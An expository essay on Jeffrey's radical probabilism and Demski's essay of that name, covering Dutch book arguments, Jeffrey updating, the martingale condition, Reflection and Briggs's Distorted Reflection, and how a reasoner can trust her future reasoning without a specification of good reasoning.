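# Trusting one's own future reasoning without being able to specify good reasoning

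## A reasoner that cannot say what good reasoning is

To trust one's own future reasoning is to expect that thinking longer will lead to better beliefs than one has now. Most people have some of this trust. For example, someone who cannot decide whether a huge population of barely happy people would be better than a small and very happy one may put the question off for a year. She expects that after reading about it, arguing with friends and thinking it over, she will have an answer that deserves more confidence than her present hunch. But she could not say in advance which ways of spending the year would count as thinking well. She might mention taking objections seriously and watching out for wishful thinking, but she probably knows people who took every objection seriously and still reached an absurd conclusion.

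AI alignment researcher Abram Demski's 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism* puts this difficulty in a formal setting. The title is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's name for his own theory of rational belief. Jeffrey rejected the more common theory, in which every rational change of mind follows a single formula. If that theory were right, the woman with the population question would have her rule, at least in principle.

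### Credences, bets and calculation

Both theories start from the idea that belief comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of a person who believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. She has made a mistake, because six is an even number. Betting gives credences their numerical meaning. In Jeffrey's *Probability and the art of judgment* (1985), a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 20 percent would barely accept a bet on rain at 4:1, winning four if it rains for every one he loses if it stays dry.

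A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the reasoner, that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose she has a credence of 60 percent in rain and also 60 percent in no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, so she spends $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, equates coherence with immunity to Dutch books, and credits Bruno de Finetti with the result that credences are immune exactly when they fit into some assignment that obeys the probability axioms. Coherence leaves a lot open. In one of Jeffrey's examples, a person has a credence of 0.3 in claim A and 0.8 in claim B. Her credence that both are true can then be anything from 0.1 (since 0.3 and 0.8 add up to 0.1 more than 1) to 0.3 (since A and B cannot both be true more often than A is).

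So much for credences at one time. Bayesian updating, or conditioning, is a rule for changing them. A reasoner's conditional credence in a hypothesis H given evidence E is her credence that both are true divided by her credence in E. On learning E, she adopts this old conditional credence as her new credence in H:

$$P_{n+1}(H) = P_n(H \mid E)$$

Someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number raises her credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides this process into two stages. Her credence in the evidence first rises to 1 without inference, and she then infers her other credences by the formula.

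Thinking longer does not fit this picture well. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. For example, a person may give a one in ten chance that the billionth digit of pi is 7, although she has nothing left to observe. Or suppose the person with credences of 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B works out that A and B are logically incompatible. Her credence that both are true must now be 0, which is below the minimum of 0.1 that her starting credences allow. As Jeffrey remarks, she has to abandon at least one of those credences, and the axioms do not determine which. She also cannot condition on her discovery, because the axioms already required her to give every logical truth a credence of 1, including the one she has just noticed.

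### Changing one's mind without a plan

Jeffrey's own objection to conditioning began with the evidence. In an example he borrowed from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, a listener is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare. She knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and has about equal credence in each. When she hears the voice, she becomes 90 percent sure that it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound changed her credence, but she cannot put them into a sentence, and she would not recognise the immensely long sentence if somebody else wrote it out. So she has nothing to condition on. Jeffrey insists that this inability is not a sign of irrationality, and that she can still have had good reason to be pretty sure.

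He offered a more general formula for such cases. Let H be the claim that the reader, whoever he is, loved Vivien Leigh. Suppose the listener's credence in H is 0.95 if the reader is Olivier and 0.05 if he is Gielgud. Her overall credence in H begins at 0.5. After she hears the voice, it becomes the weighted average 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. This is a Jeffrey update, and it is correct as long as the two conditional credences don't change, a condition Jeffrey called rigidity. Conditioning is the special case in which one of the weights is 1.

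The formula gives less guidance than it seems to. Jeffrey points out that rigidity holds for practically any change of mind if one divides the possibilities finely enough, down to complete descriptions of how things might be, but he adds that using such a division amounts to starting over from scratch. The formula fits a change of mind caused by a week of fever as well as one that comes from a year of careful study, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart.

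The usual argument for keeping conditional credences fixed is a Dutch book spread over time. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in E and a conditional credence of 0.6 in H given E, but would lower her credence in H to 0.4 on learning E. A bookie who knows this sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if H is true, and promises a refund if E is false. She also bets him ten cents at even odds that E is true. If E is false, she gets her refund and loses the ten-cent bet. If E is true, she wins ten cents, but her credence in H falls and she sells the ticket back for 40 cents, losing twenty, so she is again ten cents poorer.

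Demski objects that the bookie can choose the right side of the bets only if he can foresee the agent's update. If she had been going to raise her credence to 0.8 on learning E, the same bets would have left her thirty cents ahead whenever E came true. People unsurprisingly lose money to bookies who know things they don't, so in a fair test the bookie should know no more than she does. The argument then shows only that *if* she knows how she will update, she should do it by conditioning, or by a Jeffrey update where the evidence is uncertain. Huttegger's (2017) book chapter *Radical Probabilism*, which shares its title with Demski's essay, draws a similar boundary. When an agent learns that a factual proposition is true, conditioning is the only dynamically consistent rule, meaning the only one on which her earlier and later credences cohere. Jeffrey's programme treats this kind of learning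 as one of many legitimate kinds.

The remaining changes of mind are those that a reasoner could not have laid down as a rule in advance, which Demski calls fluid updates. By contrast, he says, a person may already know that if a UFO landed in her yard and little green men climbed out, she would conclude that she was hallucinating. But if she came across a convincing proof that P=NP, she would not know what to think and would have to consider it carefully. P=NP is the claim that whenever a computer can check a solution to a problem quickly, a computer can also find one quickly, and most computer scientists think it is false. She may well have a conditional credence in P=NP given that some convincing-looking proof turns up, but what she will believe after studying this particular proof for a month depends on whether its steps hold, and she cannot work that out before she sees them.

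Demski presents the obvious objection as an imagined conversation between Jeffrey and a defender of the single formula. The defender says that epistemology ought to tell people how to form beliefs, which means giving them a formula, but a formula makes their updates predictable, and that brings back the argument for conditioning. Demski's Jeffrey answers that one can give useful advice without a formula. The defender replies that he is certainly never going to design an artificial intelligence that way. Demski has some sympathy with the defender. He writes that he can't imagine taking much interest in the theory if it were not for logical uncertainty, which Jeffrey hardly considered. Designers who know a machine's program line by line may still be unable to tell what it will conclude before it finishes running.

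Demski's account still constrains the reasoner. She cannot raise a credence from zero, her present credence has to match the average of what she expects it to become, and her credences must eventually converge. If her credence in some claim kept rising above 60 percent and falling below 40 forever, a bookie could repeatedly buy tickets on the claim from her at 40 cents and sell them back at 60. (That argument belongs to one formal version of the theory; other versions prove convergence differently.) These conditions apply to the whole course of her beliefs and rule out almost no single change of mind.

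### Ignorance of the conclusion, of the rule and of the standard

People can fail to predict their later beliefs for quite different reasons, and trusting those beliefs is much easier in some cases than in others.

The person wondering about the billionth digit of pi may lack only the answer. She has a program that computes digits of pi, and she knows how it works and that it is correct. She will believe whatever it prints, and her trust is not puzzling.

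The listener with the Shakespeare recording cannot state the rule she uses to identify the actor from the sound. She does know that a good rule would pick out the right actor, and she can check the record sleeve to see whether hers has. After fifty recordings she would have a fair idea of how far to trust her ear, but she would be no closer to describing what it does.

The woman with the population question doesn't know the standard for good reasoning, and she has nowhere to look it up. Suppose a neuroscientist told her exactly how her brain would work on the question over the coming year and what answer it would reach. She would still have to ask whether that was a good way to think about the question.

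Even a known rule such as Bayesian updating can be a poor one. Demski describes a reasoner who considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. She gives each half her credence and conditions on every toss. The coin is actually fair. Each extra head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-heavy hypothesis, so once she has seen ten more heads than tails, she is over 99.9 percent sure of it. With probability 1, a fair coin will produce such a surplus, then an equal surplus of tails, and keep alternating between the two forever. She would predict the tosses better if her credences stayed close to one half.

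A defender of conditioning can blame her starting credences, which ruled out a fair coin. Demski's Jeffrey replies that the real world is too big to appear on anybody's list of hypotheses, so every reasoner is in some version of her position. One side could keep revising the starting credences while the other kept looking for new counterexamples, and Demski is not sure who would win. According to Richard Bradley's *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey himself denied that there is any ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world, so he would not have expected the revisions to arrive at a perfect set. Both sides can at least see from the tosses that she predicted badly, but a year of thought about population ethics produces no comparable evidence.

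Demski asks what a radical probabilist trusts. She has a concept of a "virtuous epistemic process", and she is willing to believe the next output of such a process. An epistemic process is whatever takes a reasoner from her present beliefs to her later ones, including observation, calculation and reflection. She doesn't trust a future belief merely because she will hold it, since a drug could have caused it. Demski concedes that people can be in this position without knowing what counts as virtuous reasoning, even by their own standards. Most of us expect philosophical reflection to improve our views, but, he writes, "we don't have a clean specification of our own thinking process", and we cannot say exactly which ways of continuing it would be virtuous.

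He adds that this has some implications for AI alignment but says he won't try to spell them out. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for research partners, he names self-trust as the bottleneck in keeping AI systems from modifying themselves in harmful ways. He hopes the same line of work will help people understand when they can justifiably trust such systems.

Coherence seems too weak to be the missing standard. Demski notes that two reasoners can both be perfectly rational according to radical probabilism and still not trust each other at all, however long either of them thinks. A reader asked whether someone might have so loose a notion of virtue that she trusted whatever she came to believe next. Demski admitted that his account of virtuous processes does not follow from the axioms. He considered it the sensible interpretation of them and agreed that it needed more work. So a reasoner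 who meets every condition of coherence still has to get her idea of virtue from somewhere else.

Some critics doubt that a follower of Jeffrey is entitled to such an idea. They ask how one person's judgement can be better than another's if probabilities are subjective. Lyle Zynda, in *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022), counts this among the main challenges to Jeffrey's view and argues that Jeffrey's theory can meet it. If Zynda is right, the woman with the population question can consistently go on believing that some ways of spending her year are better than others, though she still has no way of telling which.

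## What self-trust requires of present beliefs

A person who trusts her future reasoning has to let that trust affect what she believes today. Suppose the woman with the population question knew that after a year of careful thought she would be 90 percent confident that the smaller, happier population is better. If she thinks that year of thought would improve on her present hunch, it would be odd for her to stay at 50 percent until the year is over. In practice she doesn't know how confident she will be, but she can have credences about it, and those ought to fit with her credence in the claim itself.

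The usual argument for this is a Dutch book. The Dutch book for Bayesian updating fails against someone who can't predict her own updates, so this one might fail too, depending on what the bookie has to know.

### What the bookie may know

In the earlier example, the bookie could foresee that the reasoner would lower her credence in H to 0.4 on learning E. Suppose now that neither of them knows how she will react, and that she thinks learning E is equally likely to move her to 0.4 or to 0.8. If E is false, she still loses ten cents on the same bets. If E is true, she either loses ten cents or gains thirty, for an average gain of ten. Since her credence in E is 0.5, she considers the bets fair, and the bookie has no sure profit. Yet if E is true, she will violate the conditioning formula whichever way she moves, because her credence in H conditional on E was 0.6.

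Demski's standard for a fair contest is that the bookie knows everything she currently believes, but not what will happen in the world or what she will believe later. (Logical uncertainty complicates this standard, because a fast enough bookie might calculate her future beliefs from her present ones.)

### The martingale condition

Let P_n(X) be her credence in a claim X at time n, and let m be some later time. E_n stands for the expected value of a quantity according to her credences at time n. The martingale condition is

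$$P_n(X) = E_n[P_m(X)]$$

For example, if she thinks her credence has a 25 percent chance of ending up at 0.9 and a 75 percent chance of ending up at 0.5, it should be 0.6 now. She may be sure she will change her mind, but she can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average. Probability theorists call any quantity that behaves like this, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair game, a "martingale".

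Suppose she breaks the condition. Her credence in X is 0.6 now, but she expects it to average 0.5 at time m. She pays the bookie 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if X is true. He pays her 50 cents for a certificate that obliges her to pay him an amount in dollars equal to her credence in X at time m. She considers both prices fair.

If her credence at time m is 0.9, she owes the bookie 90 cents on the certificate. She also values her ticket at 90 cents, so he buys it back at that price and the two payments cancel. If her credence is 0.2, both payments are 20 cents and cancel again. She paid 60 cents for the ticket and received 50 for the certificate, so she loses ten cents whatever she comes to believe and whether or not X is true. If her present credence were lower than the average she expects, the bookie would reverse every trade.

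He only needs to know her price for the certificate. That price depends only on what she believes now, so he never has to guess which way she will go.

Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, compares credences with market prices. Suppose an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader can collect $3 today for promising to deliver an orange tomorrow, and spend $2 of it on two apples. Tomorrow he can trade one apple for the orange he owes, even if apples cost only $1. He keeps the other apple and the remaining dollar, without having had to predict the price of apples. The same reasoning applies to tickets that pay out if a claim is true. As long as a dollar keeps its value overnight, a person's credence in the claim today must lie between the lowest and highest credences she might have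 tomorrow. This weaker requirement holds even if she has no opinion about which of those credences is more likely.

The martingale condition also restores part of the case for conditioning. Suppose she will know by time m whether E is true. Her credence at time m that H and E are both true will then equal her credence in H if E is true, and 0 if E is false. Applying the condition to the claim "H and E", and dividing by her credence in E, gives

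$$P_n(H \mid E) = E_n[P_m(H) \mid E]$$

So her credence in H after learning E can differ from her conditional credence, but must equal it on average. The reasoner who might go to 0.4 or 0.8 passes this test, because the average is 0.6. Demski recommends this as a practical rule without proving it, and suspects it needs extra conditions, such as a credence in E above zero.

Skyrms points out that Jeffrey's more general formula does not guarantee the martingale condition. The listener with the Shakespeare recording could keep all her conditional credences fixed and still expect to end up 90 percent sure that the speaker is Gielgud, whichever voice she hears. Her present credence is 0.5, so a bookie could profit from her.

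Skyrms also shows which added assumptions make Jeffrey's formula compulsory. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.9 in B if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. Tomorrow something will shift her credence in A, and the day after that she will learn whether A is true. If nothing she learns bears on B except through A, her credence in B on the last day will be either 0.9 or 0.2. So if her credence in A tomorrow is 0.6, her credence in B tomorrow has to be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, as the formula prescribes. The argument requires her to know in advance that what she learns will affect B only through A. Someone about to spend a year working on population ethics can't know this, because she may notice a connection between two claims she had never considered together.

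### Expectations about one's own beliefs

A reader of Demski's essay objected that the proof of the martingale condition seems to assume the bookie knows how the reasoner will update, just after Demski had stipulated that he doesn't. Demski replied that neither the bookie nor the reasoner needs to know this. The reasoner may think a very broad range of later credences is possible, but they still have an expected value, and the trades depend only on that value. For example, if she considers every credence between 0 and 1 equally likely, her expected later credence is 0.5.

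This seems right about the bookie, but it assumes that she has credences about her later credences. Skyrms thinks that these may be less problematic than ordinary ones. By tomorrow she will know what her credence is, so someone can settle a bet about it, whereas the truth about the original claim might never come out, as in population ethics. But the proof also requires her to price a ticket that pays only if X is true, and she has little reason to pay 60 cents for a ticket that nobody will ever redeem. Skyrms avoids this problem by assuming that we eventually find out the truth about everything, "perhaps on Judgment Day".

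She may also have no single price for the certificate. Suppose she would pay at most 40 cents for it and would not sell it for less than 70, while she would buy or sell a ticket on X at 60. A bookie who buys the certificate from her and sells her the ticket loses ten cents. If he sells her the certificate and buys the ticket, he loses twenty. So she is safe as long as her price for the ticket stays between her two prices for the certificate, even though she has no single expected value to put into the equation. Demski's reply therefore works for a reasoner who has a precise credence in everything, including claims about herself. A real person who has hardly any idea what she will think in a year is much less constrained.

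### Strong self-trust

The martingale condition is about averages. Strong self-trust applies to each possible later credence separately:

$$P_n(X \mid P_m(X) = y) = y$$

Her present credence in a claim, conditional on her later credence in it being 0.9, is 0.9, and the same holds for every other number. Philosophers call this condition Reflection, though some use that name for the condition on averages. Briggs describes Reflection in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) as treating one's future selves as experts.

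The comparison with experts is quite exact. A patient who completely trusts her doctor about whether she has pneumonia will have a credence of 0.9 that she has it, given that the doctor's credence is 0.9. The formula does not require the expert to be a later stage of the same person. According to Spohn (2023), Haim Gaifman proposed this more general reading in 1986.

The martingale condition follows from strong self-trust in a few steps. She divides the possibilities according to what her later credence will be, and adds up her credence in X across them:

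$$P_n(X) = \sum_y P_n(P_m(X)=y)\,P_n(X \mid P_m(X)=y) = \sum_y P_n(P_m(X)=y)\,y = E_n[P_m(X)]$$

The first step holds for any coherent credences. The second replaces the conditional credence with y, which strong self-trust allows. The result is, by definition, the expected value of her later credence.

Skyrms derives strong self-trust from the prices of two tickets. Suppose a reasoner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her credence in X tomorrow will be 0.9, but her present credence in X, conditional on that, is only 0.6. She prices a ticket worth a dollar if tomorrow's credence is 0.9 at 50 cents, and a ticket worth a dollar if tomorrow's credence is 0.9 *and* X is true at 30 cents. A bookie sells her nine tenths of the first ticket for 45 cents and buys the second from her for 30. If tomorrow's credence is anything other than 0.9, both tickets are worthless and he keeps the difference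 of 15 cents. If it is 0.9, he owes her 90 cents on the first ticket, but she will pay him 90 cents to buy back the second, because her credence in X is now 0.9, so he still keeps 15 cents. She can prevent this only if she prices the second ticket at nine tenths of the first, which requires a conditional credence of 0.9.

If she spreads her credence smoothly over all the values between 0 and 1 that her later credence could take, each exact value has a credence of zero, and her credence conditional on it is undefined. Spohn describes a repair that Skyrms proposed in 1980, which uses intervals instead of exact values. Conditional on her later credence lying between 0.85 and 0.95, her present credence should also lie in that range. Demski warns that strong self-trust is still a bit too strong. Logical inductors, which are computable reasoners that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without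 limit, satisfy only a slightly weaker condition.

Skyrms observes that under strong self-trust, once a reasoner has credences about her later credences, coherence requires her to change her mind by conditioning, the single formula that Jeffrey's opponents defend. She conditions on the claim that her credences will be such and such. She would therefore have to know her new credences before she could use the formula to work them out, so it can't help her decide what to think.

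### A pill that tosses a coin

A reasoner can satisfy the martingale condition without having strong self-trust. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in X and is about to take a pill that will set her credence to 0.9 or 0.1, depending on a fair coin toss and regardless of whether X is true. Her expected later credence is 0.5, so the martingale condition holds. But if she learned that the pill would set her credence to 0.9, she would learn only how the coin lands and nothing about X, so her present credence in X given that outcome is still 0.5.

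Compare this with a year of study that she also expects to leave her at 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The difference is that she expects the study to push her towards the truth nine times out of ten. Her present credences in the four possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Pill | Year of study |
|---|---|---|
| Later credence 0.9, X true | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Later credence 0.9, X false | 0.25 | 0.05 |
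| Later credence 0.1, X true | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Later credence 0.1, X false | 0.25 | 0.45 |

In both columns she has an even chance of ending up at 0.9, so the martingale condition gives the same result for the pill and the study. Strong self-trust can distinguish them because it also depends on how often X is true when she ends up at 0.9.

This matters if she has to leave decisions to her later self. Suppose that once her credence in X has reached 0.9, someone will offer her a ticket on X for 70 cents, and she will buy it. She now expects the ticket to be worth 90 cents if she reached that credence by studying, but only 50 cents if she reached it by taking the pill. So she can trust her later self with the purchase if she is going to spend the year studying, but she would do well to lock her purse away before taking the pill.

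Skyrms's bookie can exploit her if she takes the pill. Her price for a ticket that pays if her later credence is 0.9 and X is true is 25 cents, rather than the 45 cents that strong self-trust would require, so he is sure of a 20-cent profit. But it is hard to see what she has done wrong. She could protect herself by raising her conditional credence to 0.9, but then she would be treating a coin toss as evidence about X. Even the martingale condition can be too strict. If her credence in X had been 0.6 before she took the pill, her expected later credence would still have been 0.5, and she would have been open to the ten-cent Dutch book. Yet being about to be drugged would hardly have been a reason to lower her credence to 0.5.

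Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from cases in which someone has good reason to distrust her future credences. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) points out that the Dutch book argument for conditioning carries over to Reflection, which most philosophers find implausible, so one may suspect that the argument for conditioning is also flawed. Briggs tries to save the argument for conditioning by holding that the Dutch book for Reflection reveals only self-doubt, which need not be incoherent. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* contends that Briggs's test for distinguishing self-doubt from incoherence sets the bar for coherence too high and wrongly counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherent.

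Briggs's diagnosis seems correct, at least in the case of the pill. The bookie profits by trading with the woman before and after she takes it, each time at prices she considers fair. His profit shows that her earlier and later credences don't fit together, but not that the earlier ones were at fault, and she can already say that the later ones will be. For someone who trusts her later credences, as she might before a year of study, the same loss would be a reason to revise her present beliefs.

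### The origin of Reflection

The idea is older than the name "Reflection". Spohn finds it implicit, or nearly explicit, in Bruno de Finetti's philosophy of probability from 1937. Spohn (in 1978) and Michael Goldstein (in 1983) proposed what Spohn calls the iteration principle, which he considers almost equivalent to Reflection. The title of Goldstein's paper, *The Prevision of a Prevision*, uses de Finetti's word for an expected value.

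In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen used a Dutch book argument to defend the principle, which he called Reflection. Critics answered with examples that mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. Others objected to precise numerical credences or to Dutch book arguments in general. Van Fraassen (1995) replied with a new argument that did not rely on Dutch books.

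Huttegger credits Skyrms with generalising van Fraassen's principle into the martingale condition. He values both because they let us say that someone has learned consistently even when she can't express what she learned as a proposition. The listener with the Shakespeare recording is in that position.

Skyrms also considers an infinite sequence of days. A reasoner who satisfies the martingale condition every day must be certain that her credence in X will converge. The standard proof assumes that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up in the ordinary way, which de Finetti's approach does not allow it to assume. Skyrms cites Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002) for a version that doesn't need this assumption.

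However, this is certainty only according to her own credences. The reasoner who considered two biased coins and ruled out a fair one conditions on every toss, so she satisfies the martingale condition and is therefore certain that her credences will settle on one coin or the other. If the coin is actually fair, they never settle. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only the possibilities to which she gave some credence.

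### From trusting the present self to trusting the later one

Aaron Bronfman describes a plausible intuitive argument that a person ought to satisfy Reflection if she believes she will reason well and gain information over time. The corresponding formal arguments also assume that she has perfect access to her own beliefs, which has no obvious connection with reasoning well.

Suppose a woman will look at a barometer tomorrow and condition on the reading. Her credence in rain is 0.8 given a low reading and 0.2 given a high one. If she knows these numbers and learns that her credence in rain tomorrow will be 0.8, she can infer that the reading will be low. Her present credence in rain, given this information, is therefore 0.8, as Reflection requires.

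But few people know their conditional credences to a decimal place. If she isn't sure whether her present credence in rain given a low reading is 0.8 or 0.7, she also learns from the news that it is 0.8. If she believes she is always too gloomy about the weather, she might then put the chance of rain at only 0.7, and Reflection would fail even though she expects to condition perfectly.

Bronfman proposes replacing perfect access with an assumption of self-trust, which is formally weaker and, he argues, improves the intuitive argument. A natural way to state the assumption is that if a person supposes her present credences are some particular set of numbers, then under that supposition she agrees with those numbers. Anyone with perfect access satisfies this automatically, because she is already certain what her credences are. The woman with the barometer can satisfy it without that certainty,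 as long as she doesn't think she is too gloomy. Reflection then follows if she is also sure that she will condition on what she learns.

So her trust in tomorrow's credence depends on trusting her present credences and believing that she will reason well in between. With a barometer, she can say what reasoning well involves. The woman with the population question may trust her present credences just as much, but she can't say what she is counting on herself to do during the year.

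## Telling further thinking from disruption

The woman with the population question would defer to the credence she reaches after a year of study, but not to one that a pill had set at random. Most real influences on her thinking will be harder to classify than these two, and she has no general rule for classifying them. Philosophers have looked for such a rule by collecting examples of changes of mind that nobody should defer to.

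### Drugs and forgotten dinners

Briggs retells two well-known cases from 1991. In one, David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 percent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman is certain she is about to take it. She can work out that she will soon have a credence of 0.99 that she can fly, so strong self-trust requires her to have that credence now, while she is still sober. But the fact that she will take LSQ is no evidence that she can fly.

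William Talbott gives a case of ordinary forgetting. A man is eating spaghetti for dinner. He will eventually forget this and remember only that he has spaghetti one night in ten. His later credence that he ate spaghetti tonight will therefore be 0.1, but he would be foolish to doubt it now. The later credence is reasonable because it fits everything he will remember, but he has more information now than he will have then.

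*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) discusses a proposal that Reflection should not apply when someone expects to lose information. Spohn keeps Reflection for favourable changes and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones. The dinner example shows why the backward-looking principle is natural. The man will later think there is a one in ten chance that he was once certain he was eating spaghetti, and a nine in ten chance that he was certain he was eating something else. His expected earlier credence in spaghetti is therefore 0.1, the same as his later credence. He satisfies the martingale condition with the two times swapped and his earlier self as the expert.

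A person can use Spohn's two principles only if she knows whether a change is favourable. In Briggs's example, an agnostic is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists, meaning roughly that they think people may choose what to believe. She thinks studying there would very likely make her believe in God. Whether she should already be more confident that God exists depends on whether studying there would educate her or just wear her down, and she may not know which. The woman with the population question would be in much the same position if she spent her year in a philosophy department where nearly everyone already agreed on the answer.

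### Van Fraassen's two defences

Van Fraassen had another reason besides the Dutch book for holding on to Reflection in 1984. *Reflections on Reflection* (Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, 1994) connects the principle to his view of what people do when they state their credences. In his view, someone who says that her credence in rain is 0.8 is making a commitment, a bit like a promise, rather than describing her own psychology. A promise loses its force if the speaker adds that she doesn't expect to keep it, and a statement about rain seems to weaken in a similar way if the speaker won't stand behind what she is going to think tomorrow.

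This is most convincing for changes of mind that are up to the person. A woman can sincerely promise to drive her friend to the airport while admitting that she wouldn't manage it if somebody drugged her first. In the same way, she can commit herself to a credence and disown any change the drug LSQ would make to it.

Van Fraassen's 1995 defence takes account of this. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) quotes a version of Reflection that requires only that a person's present credence lie within the range of credences she may come to have. If she is certain to take LSQ, that range contains only 0.99, and her present credence is far outside it. Van Fraassen concludes that such a person "cannot regard herself as following a rational policy for opinion change". She can agree, because being drugged was not a policy she had adopted for changing her opinions.

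Van Fraassen also argued that conditioning entails Reflection. Briggs cites Jonathan Weisberg's objection that the argument confuses the opinions a person might actually reach with those she *thinks* she might reach. For example, a woman who will condition perfectly all week may still suspect that someone has put LSQ in her coffee. She then violates Reflection, even though her reasoning never goes wrong.

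Huttegger builds on the 1995 defence. He treats the Dutch book as a diagnostic tool that reveals a mismatch, as it did with the pill, but doesn't determine what to do about it. He counts forgetting as epistemically irrational too, but adds that it can be quite rational to accept some irrationality of this kind to avoid other drawbacks. Nobody would want to memorise every dinner, for example, though it still seems a little harsh to call the man irrational for forgetting his spaghetti.

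On this reading, a person who violates Reflection can't also think that she will form her later credences rationally. So the woman with the population question must hold consistent attitudes toward her year of thought, but this requirement doesn't help her decide which attitudes to hold.

### Discounting for expected error

Briggs tries to say exactly when Reflection holds. A person must be certain that she will condition on what she learns and that what she learns will be true. She must also know her own credences, be able to divide her possible evidence into separate cases, and be sure that conditioning is the right way to update. Under these conditions, strong self-trust follows from the ordinary rules of probability, and Briggs calls this restricted principle Qualified Reflection.

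Hardly anyone is certain of these things, so Briggs adds a correction for expected error, Distorted Reflection:

$$P_n(X \mid P_m(X) = r) = r - D_r$$

To find D_r, the reasoner supposes that her later credence will be r. For each body of evidence B she might have by then, she takes the difference between r and the credence that B would justify by her present lights. She then averages these differences according to how likely each B is:

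$$D_r = \sum_B \left[r - P_n(X \mid B,\, P_m(X)=r)\right] P_n(B \mid P_m(X)=r)$$

In Patrick Maher's example of the persuasive magician, Persi has watched someone toss a fair coin. A listener is 90 percent sure that he knows how it landed, and if he doesn't know, he is guessing. He is so eloquent that she will be certain of whatever he tells her. If he says heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows and a 5 percent chance that he guessed correctly, so her credence in heads should be 0.95. Her later credence will be 1, so D is 0.05.

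If nothing she might learn could justify a belief that she can fly, the correction D for LSQ is the full distance from her present credence to 0.99, and she should ignore the prediction about herself. Briggs also considers a version in which God might descend from the clouds and announce that she can fly. Suppose she gives this and her taking LSQ a one percent chance each, and treats them as independent. If she learned only that she was going to be 99 percent sure she could fly, she should be about 50 percent sure now. The correction therefore depends on how likely the bad causes of a belief are compared with the good ones.

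Briggs sides with Reflection in one supposed counterexample, which is based on a case by Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. Bovens's intuition is that she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs replies that if she expects to receive true and unmisleading evidence, and to handle it properly, she should lower her credence today. This seems right, and the case differs from the drug case because the scientist expects to change her mind for good reasons, which gives her a reason to change it now.

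A small D doesn't always mean that someone trusts herself. Green and Hitchcock describe "Rational Joe", who expects to overrate his evidence about as much as he underrates it. The errors cancel on average, so he satisfies Reflection. Briggs considers this a lucky coincidence, because Joe has no information about which way he will go wrong.

D is also hard to calculate for someone who plans to think rather than observe. The formula compares her later credence with the credence her evidence would justify. If the woman with the population question spends her year going over considerations she already has, conditioning can't tell her what credence they justify, because she needs the year to work that out. Briggs proves that D always equals r minus P_n(X | P_m(X) = r), so she can state D as the amount by which she would discount her later credence, but she still has nothing to calculate that discount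 from.

The William James University case is difficult for the same reason. Briggs can treat the university as a corrupting influence, as an education in a new kind of evidence, or as a mixture of the two. The formulas yield sensible results in each case, but the student has to choose the description. Briggs also concedes that the account can't accommodate an education that justifiably led the student to question conditioning itself.

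### Switching from one process to another

Demski's pill is a psychedelic that alters the reasoner's beliefs arbitrarily. Suppose her credences so far are P_1, P_2, ..., P_n. Thinking hard for a while will move her to P_{n+1}, whereas taking the pill will move her to some other credences Q, from which she will continue to R and S. Demski's radical probabilist trusts the process that leads to P_{n+1} because she considers it virtuous, but she doesn't trust a disruption of that process unless she has a special reason to.

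Demski doesn't require her credences after the pill to be incoherent or otherwise defective. He considers two processes, P_1, P_2, P_3… and Q_1, Q_2, Q_3…, that are both rational by the standards of his theory. The sequence P_1, P_2, P_3, Q_4, Q_5… may still be irrational, because at stage 3 the reasoner need not trust Q_4 or anything after it.

For example, suppose the woman and her brother have each been thinking about the population question for three months. Her credence that the smaller, happier population is better is 0.6, and his is 0.3. Each expects their credence next month to equal their current one on average, so both satisfy the martingale condition. She also expects his next credence to average 0.3. Now suppose she learns that an accident will give her his credences from the fourth month onwards. Her expected later credence is now 0.3 while her present one is still 0.6, so the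 bookie from the earlier examples can make a sure profit of 30 cents. Her brother would be happy to hold the same later credences, and no bookie could exploit him for it.

She could also have trusted her brother as completely as the patient in the earlier example trusts her doctor, at least when both siblings had thought for the same length of time. She might even trust his credence at every stage over her own, however long she had been thinking. In that case she would have moved to 0.3 as soon as he told her his view, and adopting his later credences would continue her own thinking. So whether a switch disrupts her thinking or continues it depends on what she thinks of the other process beforehand.

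This helps explain why Demski conceded to a commenter that his idea of virtue doesn't follow from the axioms. The axioms allow both her sequence and her brother's, and don't determine which one she ought to continue. Another reader complained that the theory treats virtue as a free parameter, letting her assert that her process is not the one the drug produces without giving her a way to identify her process's next member in the physical world.

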